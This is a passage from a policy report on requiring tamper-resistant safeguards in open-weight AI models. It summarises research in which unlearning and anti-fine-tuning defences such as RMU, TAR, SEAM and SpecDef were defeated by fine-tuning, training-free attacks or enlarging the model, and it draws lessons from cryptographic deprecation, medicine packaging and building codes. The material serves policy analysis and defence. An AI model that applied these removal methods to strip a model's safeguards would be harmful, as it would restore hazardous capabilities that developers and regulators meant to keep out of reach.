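| Method | Biology score | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) | Unlearning score |
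|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

A regulator who ranked these methods by their results before any attack would have chosen circuit breaking or ELM, which lost almost all their effect under attack. Ranking them by their results after tampering would have favoured TAR, but the TAR models often struggled to write fluent sentences. Che and colleagues therefore see little merit in TAR's resistance to tampering.

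An attacker may not need to retrain the model to recover unlearned knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which changing only the model's internal signals restored its WMDP biology score to 64.7%. The score had been 64.4% before unlearning, so the knowledge had evidently remained in the model.

### Newer unlearning results

Unlearning has improved in 2026. The clearest figures come from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), which adds a method called BECON to an older unlearning method. The experiment retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 60 examples of hazardous biology. The model then answered 63% of WMDP's biology questions correctly with the older method alone, and 36% with BECON added. The difference is large, but 60 examples make a very small attack compared with the main one in *Deep Ignorance*, which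 used 305 million tokens.

Two other papers report similar gains. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage to RMU on a 3-billion-parameter model. With this stage, less hazardous knowledge came back after either harmful or harmless fine-tuning. The model also learned an unrelated task better, which matters to people who adapt open models for legitimate work. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions that had forgotten equally well before the attack. Many earlier comparisons looked at how far scores rose from different starting points, which made it hard to tell which method was better. In the matched comparison, the paper's addition to an existing method still led to lower scores after the attack.

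These results justify more research, but a drafter would want other teams to confirm them with longer attacks. GRAM and DETER, the other methods with promising results in 2026, must be applied during pretraining, and nobody has shown that either works in a leading model.

### Models meant to destroy themselves

Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models in 2023. An attacker can fine-tune such a model, but doing so is meant to ruin it. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, a version for large language models.

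SEAM compares the gradients from harmful and ordinary examples, which are the directions in which training on each pushes the weights. It trains the model until the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that each step that improves harmful answers also worsens ordinary ones. The training also makes the model worse at harmful answers to begin with, so an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage to the ordinary answers.

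Wang and colleagues report that models protected with SEAM stayed largely harmless under weak attacks and collapsed under strong ones, which they call a "no-win situation for adversaries". The protected models could still learn ordinary tasks. The tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

SEAM's trap works only if the attacker trains the model. A year later, Kuo and colleagues used an attack that needs no training, and the share of harmful requests that SEAM models answered rose from 2% or less to between 73% and 96% on three public tests. They tested SEAM models they had trained themselves and counted a request as answered if any of 96 settings worked. That way of counting favours the attacker, but ten well-chosen settings were enough to reach at least 70% on each test. TAR models answered a smaller share of the harmful requests, 26% to 62%.

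Fine-tuning doesn't always trigger the trap either. *A Few Steps Further* tested a similar defence, CTRAP, on the model Zephyr. Under the strongest attack, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss an attacker could probably accept.

### A limit on slowing the attacker down

Many defences try to slow harmful training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of this approach.

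A re-test of ten older defences at several learning rates counted the steps an attacker needed to raise a model's WMDP biology score above 60%. At the fastest rate, the undefended Llama model took about 10 steps, RMU 23 and TAR 66. A filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* took about 126, but it is smaller and has a different design, so the comparison is rough. The result is still a reason for caution about filtering, because *Deep Ignorance* had reported substantial resistance over 10,000 steps of a different attack.

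The team then built a stronger barrier, SpecDef, which makes a model's error far more sensitive to small changes in its weights without altering its answers. Fine-tuning then has to use tiny steps or it becomes unstable. SpecDef takes less than 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of OpenAI's model. At high enough settings, every ordinary fine-tuning attack in the main tests wrecked the model. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to release weights.

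Rosati and colleagues then prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. Suppose the defender raises the quantity that controls the sharpness to M. An attacker who makes the model k times larger can bring it down to

M^(1/k)

If M is 1,000,000, an attacker can reduce it to 1,000 by doubling the model's size, or to 100 by tripling it. The defender can always raise M, but the model size the attacker needs grows much more slowly. In a test on a small model, making the defence a hundred times stronger raised the size needed from about four times that of the protected model to about ten times.

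The proof covers defences that work only by slowing training in this way. It doesn't rule out removing knowledge from a model, or a barrier that stops people with little skill or computing power. Rosati and colleagues think such barriers could help prevent users from weakening safeguards by accident, but wouldn't stop a state that wanted to build weapons.

### Claims and later findings

| Method | First published | Claim | Later finding | Time between |
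|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | March 2024 | Removes hazardous knowledge with little other loss | TAR's inventors restored about two-thirds of the lost biology score by fine-tuning | 5 months |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | Still refuses after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples | Qi and colleagues broke it by changing minor details of the attack | 7 months |
| TAR | August 2024 | Withstands thousands of steps | Qi and colleagues broke it in a similar way | 4 months |
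| SEAM | May 2025 | Stays harmless or collapses | Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers without training | 12 months |
| Filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | August 2025 | Resists 10,000 steps | Rosati and colleagues passed 60% on WMDP in about 126 steps | 6 months |
| SpecDef | February 2026 | Blocks ordinary fine-tuning | Its inventors proved that a larger model can undo it | None |
| BECON | November 2026 | Limits recovery from 60 examples | Too recent for much outside testing | – |

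The rows describe different kinds of failure. RMU was mainly meant to remove knowledge from a model that nobody would tamper with, so fine-tuning exposed a limit of the method more than a false claim. The delays also depend on how soon someone looked for a failure. Still, a legislature usually takes longer than four or even twelve months to pass a law.

### If a 2024 law had named the best method

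If a legislature had required the most durable method available in September 2024, TAR would have been a reasonable choice. Its preprint reported far better results than any rival, and the code was public.

If the law had required the method from Tamirisa and colleagues, developers would now have to put every covered model through hundreds of rounds of simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues recommend at least eight large data-centre chips for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Inkling has about 120 times as many parameters. A law that copied the procedure from the preprint might also have locked in the dataset that the inventors replaced in October. Models would be noticeably worse for all users, including biologists and programmers, while a skilled attacker would need only a few dozen extra training steps to remove the safeguards.

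A more cautious legislature might have required RMU. This would have burdened developers less, because RMU does little damage to a model's general ability, but attackers could have reversed most of its effect in 16 steps of fine-tuning. Under either law, developers could also have filtered their training data. However, the main evidence for filtering came out in August 2025, and a company already using the required method would have had less reason to add another.

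The lock-in argument against requiring a particular method is strongest for methods like TAR that make the model worse for ordinary users. Requiring RMU would mostly have wasted effort, unless the public or the regulator took compliance as proof of safety and neglected other defences.

### Whether a weak layer is still worth requiring

Supporters of a mandate can reply that safeguards can be useful without being unbreakable. The best evidence is a second test by Hossain and colleagues, which limited the attacker to 64 training steps and to data that was only 2% harmful. This resembles what might happen if a business fine-tuned a model on customer conversations that included a few harmful ones. They tuned two defences against the strongest attack of this kind. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another, and a version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22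 on a third. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 in every case.

Weak layers may therefore be worth having against accidents, but they add very little to a determined attacker's costs. If 5,000 training steps cost $50, the 56 extra steps that TAR required in Rosati and colleagues' test would cost 56 cents. A layer could be worth more if it covered a gap in another defence. For example, circuit breaking stopped a filtered model from using hazardous text in the prompt, but it failed once the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

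A legal mandate for tamper resistance could also lead to better methods. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, because university teams can't afford to test defences on the largest ones. Under a mandate, large developers would have to make the defences work at full size, and other companies might start selling better versions. This is a reasonable hope, but a rule that names one algorithm mostly encourages developers to find cheaper ways to run that algorithm. They would have more reason to look for a better one if the rule let them choose any method and required them to publish how it fared against outside attackers.

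## Withdrawing a required method once it has failed

If a law had required TAR or RMU in 2024, someone would have had to remove that requirement within months. Deprecating a method means formally withdrawing approval of it and setting a date after which using it no longer counts as compliance. A deprecation procedure has to specify what evidence triggers it, who judges that evidence, how long developers have to switch, what they should use instead, and what happens to the models they have already released.

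Cryptographers have long experience with most of these decisions, because their standards name specific algorithms and attacks on those algorithms keep improving. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) decides which algorithms federal agencies may use, and much of industry follows its choices.

### DES and SHA-1

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) scrambled data with a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. In 1977, the year the government adopted it, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

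The government approved DES again the next year, in NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999). This version preferred Triple DES, which applies the algorithm three times, and kept the single form for older systems. NIST did not propose withdrawing the standard until July 2004. In the proposal, it described DES as "now vulnerable to key exhaustion using massive, parallel computations", a line Trei picked out as a favourite in *DES*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. The 1998 demonstration had already shown this vulnerability.

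SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint. If attackers can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision), they can get someone to sign one and then swap in the other. SHA-1 fingerprints have 160 bits, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 calculations. According to TechCrunch's *Security researchers announce first practical SHA-1 collision attack* (2017), an attack published in 2005 cut this to 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer. Nobody could yet afford the computing time to run it. Twelve years later, Google (2017) described producing a real collision with about 2^63 calculations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 110 years on one graphics chip.

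| | DES | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 1977 | 1995 |
| First serious weakness | 1977 (key too short) | 2005 (attack on paper) |
| Practical break | 1998 | February 2017 |
| Stronger replacement standard | 2001 | 2002 |
| Official withdrawal | 19 May 2005 | By use: signatures first, the rest announced in December 2022 |
| Last permitted federal use | May 2007 | End of 2013 for new signatures, end of 2030 for remaining uses |

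NIST handled SHA-1 better. In March 2006, about a year after the theoretical attack, it told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013, still three years before anyone produced a collision. Agencies could keep using SHA-1 for purposes that don't depend on preventing collisions. Private companies were slower. The press release from CWI, the Dutch research institute that produced the collision with Google, had the subheading "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow" (CWI and Google, 2017).

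A regulator of AI safeguards would do well to copy the early trigger, and will probably find the evidence easier to judge. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, whereas experts may have to check a theoretical speed-up, even if it comes with a machine-verified proof. Most attacks on open-weight safeguards can be run, so other laboratories can repeat them. Some are theoretical, such as the proof that an attacker can undo SpecDef by enlarging the model, and it would be a mistake to ignore such a proof until someone had used it on a leading model.

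### When the standard itself is suspect

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating the random numbers from which software makes secret keys. NIST included it in a 2006 standard that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government systems, had helped to write. The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it computes a secret number r, publishes most of rQ as its output, and uses rP to set its next internal state. Suppose someone knows a number d for which

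P = dQ

Anyone who knows the number d for which P = dQ can recover rQ from the output with a little guesswork, then multiply it by d to get d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP. This gives them the next state and every later "random" number. Working out d from P and Q is infeasible, but whoever chose the two points could have picked d first and used it to calculate one point from the other.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in August 2007, but NIST left the method in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It dropped the method from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015. The change was technically easy because the standard already contained three other generators.

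Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew d, so a rule requiring a demonstrated break would have kept the method in place. The unexplained constants were reason enough to remove it. The closest equivalent for open-weight models would be a listed classifier whose training data outsiders can't inspect, particularly if the company that sells it also advises the regulator. A procedure could require the regulator to answer a credible outside challenge in writing within a fixed period. Shumow and Ferguson had no right to such an answer, and six years passed between their warning and NIST's advice to stop using the method.

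### The December 2026 announcements

Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), which NIST published on 27 October 2026, sets a timetable for retiring the public-key algorithms that protect most internet traffic, because a large quantum computer could break them. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the algorithms will be deprecated after 2030 and fully banned after 2035, with earlier deadlines for sensitive federal systems.

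The timetable lasted about five weeks. On 2 December the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that government agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

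NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also promised a faster deprecation timetable. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) takes the reported research to be lattice research that Anthropic had already published, and says the statement doesn't mention the undisclosed discoveries.

Outsiders have had to guess which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the algorithms the NSA told operators to look for with those it still accepts. He inferred that the very widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. RSA, an older method, and the larger curve P-384 might serve as stopgaps.

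The government could respond as it did because a replacement was ready. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, traces the preparation to 2015. The NSA had spent ten years urging people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, but it then told those who hadn't moved not to spend much on it, because quantum-resistant algorithms were coming. NIST ran an open process to choose them and published the first standards in 2024. NIST was preparing for quantum computers, which still can't break real encryption, but the new algorithms also avoid the weaknesses that AI found because they rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to move their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Without the 2024 standards, they would have had only stopgaps to migrate to.

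Choosing a replacement early also leaves time to reject a bad one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system relied on HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

But adopting a good replacement can take years. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, according to NIST, earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years. EconoTimes cites an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which found that none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it examined. The NSA now wants buyers to insist on "cryptographic agility", meaning enough spare memory and processing power to run a new algorithm later.

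A list of AI safeguards has no comparable backup. GRAM and DETER, the most likely replacements for ordinary filtering, remain unproven in leading models. All three methods depend on the developer recognising hazardous text, so a subject that classifiers can't identify could make all three fail, although GRAM works better than the others when labels are missing. A regulator that listed filtering would be wise to fund research on a safeguard that fails for different reasons.

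### Copies that nobody can update

A website operator can protect every later visitor by installing software that uses the new algorithm, but the developer of an open-weight model can protect only people who download its next model. Existing copies keep the safeguard they came with, and an attacker will choose whichever copy is easiest to break.

The closest parallel in cryptography is a recorded message. Spies can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a way to, and no later change of algorithm will help the sender. In a 2024 draft of its timetable, NIST presents a simple rule for this problem, known as Mosca's theorem. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years needed to change algorithms and Z the years until someone can break the old one. Users must begin the change before

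X + Y > Z

For an open-weight model, let X be the number of years a tampered copy would remain dangerous, Y the time it takes developers to stop releasing models with the old safeguard, and Z the time until someone defeats that safeguard. If X + Y exceeds Z, some models could still be dangerous after their safeguard is defeated. If X is five years and Z is one, this is true even if developers change at once, because a model released today could remain dangerous for four years after the defeat. Planning a quick replacement can shorten Y, but it doesn't protect models already released. X may be limited, since an old model adds little danger once better ones are available without safeguards, but by then the danger has moved to the newer models.

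Grace periods therefore do more harm for open weights than for encryption. Suppose developers release one covered model a month and an attack defeats the listed safeguard. If the regulator takes ten months to withdraw approval, about as long as NIST took to withdraw DES after proposing to, and then gives developers another year, they would release 22 models with a safeguard known to fail, and all of them would stay in circulation. When NIST announced the end of SHA-1's remaining uses, it gave companies eight years. A developer of open models could reasonably ask for time to finish a training run, but not for years.

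### What withdrawal can still achieve

NIST gives algorithms one of several statuses. An "acceptable" algorithm is approved for use. A "deprecated" one carries some risk, which the data's owner must weigh, so the term is milder here than in the definition above. Agencies may no longer use a "disallowed" algorithm for the stated purpose. Under "legacy use", they may use an old algorithm to process information it already protects, such as to read an old file, but not to protect new information.

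A similar distinction would suit open weights. Hospitals and laboratories could go on running the copies they have, while developers could no longer publish new models that relied on the failed safeguard. A clause for Model M might read as follows (the clause and its numbers are invented):

> The regulator shall suspend a listed method within 30 days after two independent laboratories defeat it within the attack budget. The regulator shall then withdraw the method or publish its reasons for keeping it within a further 60 days. A developer that began pretraining a model before the suspension may release that model only if it withstands the laboratories' attack. Hosting companies shall label every model that relied on a withdrawn method and remove those that the regulator names.

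The clause should also cover adapted versions, because small developers would otherwise keep publishing new models built on an old base. Developers using some bases would then have to switch to a different model, a real hardship for people who have done nothing wrong.

Removing the weakest models from hosting sites would at least make them harder to find. Labels help businesses choose a better base model. Governments can also use their purchasing power. For example, NIST says that federal agencies won't be allowed to buy cryptographic modules that still use the SHA-1 algorithm after 2030.

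Withdrawal can also affect liability. A developer that relied on a listed method in good faith has a fair defence if someone later breaks the method, but a much weaker one if it still offers the same download a year after the regulator withdrew the method. Where a law protects developers who use listed methods from penalties, that protection should not cover releases after the withdrawal date.

Attackers can learn from a public withdrawal which models to download. With encryption, keeping the details secret for a while gives users time to change algorithms. Secrecy helps less with released weights, because their holders have no equivalent change to make, though it would perhaps give hosting companies a few weeks to act. It also keeps other developers from getting the details they need to avoid the same failure. Soghoian writes that when the evidence stays secret, the public relies on hints,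 and organisations may rush into upgrades that take important systems down. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' cryptography research and wanted a "first look" at any future findings. A regulator with that power over safeguard research could delay the discovery that its own listed method had failed.

### Four legal devices

| Device | How a failed method loses approval | If nobody acts |
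|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Approval ends on a set date unless the regulator renews it | The method loses approval, even if it still works |
| Delegated list | An agency edits the list without new legislation | The method stays approved |
| "State of the art" | The developer must keep up with the field | The duty changes anyway, but nobody is sure what it requires |
| "Best available technology" | An agency identifies the best method in use and bases limits on it | The old limits stay in force |

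Under a sunset clause, approval of a method ends if the regulator delays, but renewal can become routine. The US government reviewed DES about every five years and reaffirmed it four times, the last time after it was broken in 1998. Renewal would be better evidence that a method still works if the regulator had to commission a new attack each time and publish the result.

NIST can change its list of approved algorithms without asking Congress. That is much quicker than legislation but still slow for a field in which TAR failed after four months. A regulator would need an emergency power to suspend a method first and hold the full consultation afterwards. NIST did roughly this in 2013 when it warned about Dual_EC_DRBG.

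If a law requires developers to follow the state of the art, the requirement changes as the technology does, without an amendment. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that such wording leaves officials and judges to settle disputes between experts. They can avoid this if the law refers to generally accepted practice, since they need only find out what most practitioners do, but the law then lags behind technical progress. The court also considered a stricter phrase, "the state of science and technology", under which a plant can't have a licence if the precautions that scientists consider necessary aren't yet possible. Applied to open weights, that phrase could forbid the release of any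 highly capable model.

Rules that require the best available technology often don't keep up with it either. The US Clean Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to base certain limits on the best available technology that industry can afford, and to review them regularly. That standard is flexible, but plants have to meet the fixed limits the agency sets, and the agency did not revise its 1982 limits for steam-electric power plants until 2015. The old limits relied largely on settling ponds, which let solids sink but remove little of the dissolved metal. Even in 2015 the agency kept ponds as the best available technology for some older wastewater, and a federal appeals court struck down that part of the rule in 2019.

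A delegated list that expires after about a year, with a power to suspend a method immediately, seems the best of these options for a safeguard that may last only months. It would burden the regulator, which would have to keep attacking the listed methods to test whether they still work.

### Tests wear out as well

A performance test specifies an attack budget rather than a safeguard, and attackers' budgets grow. Suppose Model M's limit of 10,000 training steps reflects what $100 buys in 2026. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same money buys 40,000 steps in 2030. A model could then pass the test while offering a quarter of the protection the drafters intended.

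NIST has the same problem with its own measure. It rates an algorithm at s bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^s operations, and it raises the minimum as computers improve. It had planned to disallow public-key algorithms rated at 112 bits, starting in January 2031. In the 2024 draft it proposed only to deprecate them, so that organisations could keep using them until they move to post-quantum algorithms. Organisations would then avoid moving twice, but they could use a weaker algorithm for longer.

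A new kind of attack can suddenly make a test obsolete. SEAM, for example, could have passed many fine-tuning tests before Kuo and colleagues defeated it without any training. The regulator would have to withdraw that test as it would a failed method, by naming a replacement and deciding which models in training may still use the old one. The one advantage is that the regulator could run the new attack on every model that had passed the old test and publish the scores.

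Certificates should state the test version and an expiry date. NIST already requires cryptographic modules in federal use to be revalidated every five years, and after 2030 it will move modules that list SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to a historical list. Five years would be far too long for an open-weight model. A buyer could still learn from an expired certificate that Model M withstood the 2026 attacks, if the hosting site showed the date next to the download.

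## What happened where other safety fields required a result

A safety test can do a lot of good even after it goes out of date. The American test for medicine bottles is one of the better examples of a rule that requires a result, although the United States took 15 years to fix a serious fault in it. New Zealand's building code and American tests for painkillers designed to be hard to abuse worked less well, for different reasons.

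### Medicine bottles and real children

In the 1950s, American manufacturers began putting safety caps on flavoured children's aspirin because young children were poisoning themselves with it. The most popular early cap stayed on by friction. According to Budnitz and Lovegrove in *The Last Mile*, many children who couldn't open it by hand used their teeth, and deaths kept rising until manufacturers adopted other designs, such as press-and-turn caps. A law requiring the most popular cap at the time would have made the weaker design compulsory.

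Congress required a result rather than a method in the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970. The current rules, in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, forbid the Consumer Product Safety Commission from prescribing specific package designs. A package must be significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time, though it doesn't have to keep every child out. It must also not be difficult for normal adults to use. For most capped bottles, testers check both requirements with panels of people.

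| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Groups of 50, up to 200 in all, aged 42 to 51 months | 100 people aged 50 to 70, of whom 70% are women |
| First attempt | 5 minutes without help | 5 minutes to open the package, using the printed instructions |
| Second attempt | 5 more minutes, after a demonstration | 1 minute to open and close an identical package |
| Pass mark | At least 85% fail to open it in the first 5 minutes, and at least 80% in the full 10 | At least 90% succeed both times |

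The children work in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. They may talk about the package and watch each other's attempts. If either child hasn't tried biting the package in the first attempt, the tester tells both children before the second that they can use their teeth. Some critics thought this made the test too strict, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995). The Commission replied that children bite packages at home but are less likely to do so in front of an adult they don't know. Testers of AI models face a similar problem when a model refuses to answer.

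Critics also wanted younger children on the panel, since two-year-olds account for almost half of poisonings. The Commission refused because the law protects every child under five, though the panel leaves out the most capable of them, those aged 52 to 59 months. The children who play the role of attackers in the test are therefore more capable than average, but not the most capable possible. Meta, by contrast, assumed that people misusing its coding model would not be experts.

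The pass marks also allow for chance. A package passes after the first 50 children only if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in the full ten. If 15% of all children could open it, it would pass this round less than 5% of the time. If the result is unclear, testers test another 50 children. Such calculations are more reliable for packages than for fine-tuning attacks, because children from several nurseries are close to a random sample and next year's four-year-olds will be about as strong and clever as this year's.

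### The adult panel

Until the 1990s, the adults on the panel were aged 18 to 45 and had five minutes to open and close one package. Many bottles passed even though people found them a nuisance, so bottles that children couldn't open in the laboratory were often left open at home. The Consumer Product Safety Commission described a survey of about 3,000 consumers in which 313 had left a child-resistant cap off, and 42% of them said they did so because it was hard to use. Another 232 had replaced the cap with an ordinary one, and 59% of them gave the same reason.

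The Commission announced in January 1983 that it was considering changes to the test, but manufacturers didn't have to satisfy the panel of older people until January 1998. Testing with older people rules out the most awkward designs, since older people as a group have more trouble with them. The one-minute limit reflects how long someone is likely to struggle with a bottle before giving up.

A durability standard for Model M needs an equivalent of the adult panel. TAR made a model much worse at general knowledge, and SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning. If a safeguard makes a model unpleasant to use, hospitals and programmers will download a model without it. The regulator should therefore require a minimum of ordinary usefulness, including the ability to learn a harmless new task, and test for it with real users as well as benchmarks.

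### Whether the caps worked

Poisonings fell after the law took effect. CDC, the US public health agency, reported that poison control centres recorded 65% fewer cases of young children swallowing aspirin or its substitutes, and that deaths fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compared cases before the caps became compulsory with cases two to three years later, and estimated that they fell by 45% to 55% for children's aspirin and 40% to 45% for other aspirin.

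An economic analysis from 1984 disputed this. It found no significant effect on aspirin poisonings and an alarming rise in poisonings from painkillers in general after 1972. Its explanation was that parents had grown careless, leaving difficult caps off, leaving bottles within reach because they thought children couldn't open them, and taking less care with products the rule didn't cover.

The CDC figures give little sign that carelessness spread to other products, though the argument is plausible. Emergency visits by young children who had swallowed unregulated products rose from 51,000 to 56,000, but the rate barely changed, from 3.2 to 3.3 per thousand children. Comparisons over time can't isolate the caps' effect, because manufacturers also limited the amount of medicine in a container and poison centres gave parents advice. The caps probably prevented many poisonings even if some parents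 became less careful. Budnitz and Lovegrove note that researchers credit the caps with preventing more than a thousand deaths.

Adults still defeat the packaging by taking pills out of it. *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children* (Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, 2017) examined 4,496 calls to five poison centres. In 51.5% of the calls involving prescription medicine, someone had taken the pills out of their original packaging before the child got to them. When people had moved the pills to another container, it was usually a weekly pill organiser. Testing the bottle could not have revealed this problem, because the child never had to open it.

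An equally lenient pass mark would be dangerous for open-weight models for two reasons. First, *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a recent review, describes child-resistant containers mainly as a way to delay a child until an adult can step in, and nobody is likely to step in while someone fine-tunes a downloaded model at home. Second, a child who opens a bottle opens only that bottle, so a rule that lets one child in five succeed still protects the other four. If one attacker in five can remove a model's safeguards, that attacker can share the modified model with the four who can't.

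### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code in 1991. A government review five years earlier had found the old system expensive and inconsistent, with little room for cheaper ways of building. According to *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004), the new law set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders decide how to meet them. A new agency, the Building Industry Authority, was to publish some acceptable solutions. Builders who wanted to use another method had to convince the local council or a private certifier that it would work. Unusually, the law did not specify any inspections during construction.

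In the mid-1990s, problems began to appear in flats and expensive houses covered with panels or coatings that imitate stucco, as water got in behind the cladding. Up to 18,000 homes were reportedly affected, many of them around Auckland. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) report in *Weathertight buildings* that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the total liability at NZ$11.3 billion. They say many people see the episode as a model of how not to regulate by performance.

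The Hunn Report, from an official inquiry, criticised the code for having no performance objective about providing shelter and too little detail about moisture from outside. Councils and certifiers therefore had no clear result to check. They also lacked the knowledge to judge how a new kind of cladding would perform, and the Building Industry Authority gave them little guidance. Many private certifiers were poorly trained. Even a careful inspector would have needed good test data on the material, because a wall that will leak in five years can look sound at approval.

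The approval system made this worse. Developers could choose to build where the council was lenient, or use a private certifier instead. Councils were often lenient with builders because they wanted development. May calls the outcome a race to the bottom in approval standards, especially for unconventional designs. Once the leaks became a public scandal, insurers stopped covering certifiers, which put many out of work. Several large building firms also went into receivership. Owners trying to recover their losses often had nobody solvent to sue except the council.

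May blames weak supervision more than New Zealand's decision to regulate by result. He thinks similar problems would have arisen under its old rules, because cladding also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. But Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canada had updated its code, and American officials revised their model code, so May expects that New Zealand would have found and fixed the problem earlier under its old system. The comparison supports him, though he doesn't say how many buildings leaked in each place, so it is hard to tell how much damage the prescriptive codes prevented.

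*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* reports that New Zealand adopted a more conservative system in 2004 but kept it performance-based. The government replaced the Building Industry Authority with a department, required councils to be accredited before approving building work, and introduced licences for builders. It also published stricter instructions for keeping water out, including a drained gap behind the cladding on riskier designs. Builders could still propose other methods, but they now had a better-tested one they could use.

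The EU's Code of Practice for AI sets no attack budget or required score for fine-tuning attacks, which makes it about as vague on them as New Zealand's original building code was on keeping out rain. American rules that let developers pay their own auditors could recreate the race to the bottom, and Bullock expects this to happen in Illinois. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself, or by repeating the attacks on a sample of models and withdrawing the licences of auditors who miss obvious failures.

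### Painkillers designed to resist tampering

Opioid painkillers are a closer comparison to open weights, because the attackers are adults who own the product and can work on it in private. OxyContin is a tablet that releases the opioid oxycodone over about 12 hours. People could get the whole dose at once by crushing the original tablet and snorting or injecting it. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, switched to a tablet that is much harder to crush and turns into a thick gel when wet.

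The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence before a company can describe an opioid as abuse-deterrent on the label, but it doesn't require every opioid to resist tampering. The agency's 2015 guidance sorts the studies that provide this evidence into four categories.

| Category | What researchers do | Nearest equivalent for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | Try to crush, heat or dissolve the product, with simple and then more elaborate methods | Attack the weights with rising budgets |
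| 2. Blood levels | Measure how fast the drug enters the blood from intact and tampered products | Measure the hazardous ability an attack recovers |
| 3. Human liking | Give tampered products to experienced recreational users, who don't know which product they have, and ask how much they like the effect | Test how much the attacked model helps real people with a harmless stand-in task |
| 4. After sale | Study whether abuse, overdoses and deaths fall in practice | Look for misuse of the released model, which its developer can rarely see |

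The FDA considers all this evidence together and doesn't set one score that every product must reach. The guidance also states that an abuse-deterrent product is not abuse-proof, since people can still swallow too many tablets. A similar label for Model M would have to state that the test covered fine-tuning but not, for example, pasting hazardous text into the prompt.

The new OxyContin worked by the narrow measure. Theodore Cicero and colleagues reported in 2012 that, among more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence, the share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8% in 21 months. In 2013, the FDA let Purdue add claims about deterring injection and snorting to the label.

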